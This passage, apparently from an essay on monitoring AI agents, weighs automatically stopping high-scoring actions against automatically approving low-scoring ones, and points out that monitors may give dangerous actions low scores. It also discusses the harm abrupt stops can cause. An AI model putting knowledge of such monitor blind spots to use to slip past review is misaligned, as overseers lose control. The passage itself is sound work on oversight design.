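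This makes automatic stopping easier to justify than automatic allowing. Companies already allow nearly everything automatically, though, because unflagged actions don't reach a reviewer. They could add automatic stops for high scores without removing any existing human check, provided that people can still review and release what the software stops. They should be slower to extend automatic approval to more low-scoring actions, since the fact-checking results don't measure how often a monitor of AI agents gives a dangerous action a low score.

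Stopping an agent automatically can cause damage, such as by interrupting a payment system or leaving a security repair half finished. A person who reviews the stop an hour later may be too late to prevent that damage. For actions like these, the company needs someone available to decide immediately, or a way to pause the agent without shutting down what it is working on.
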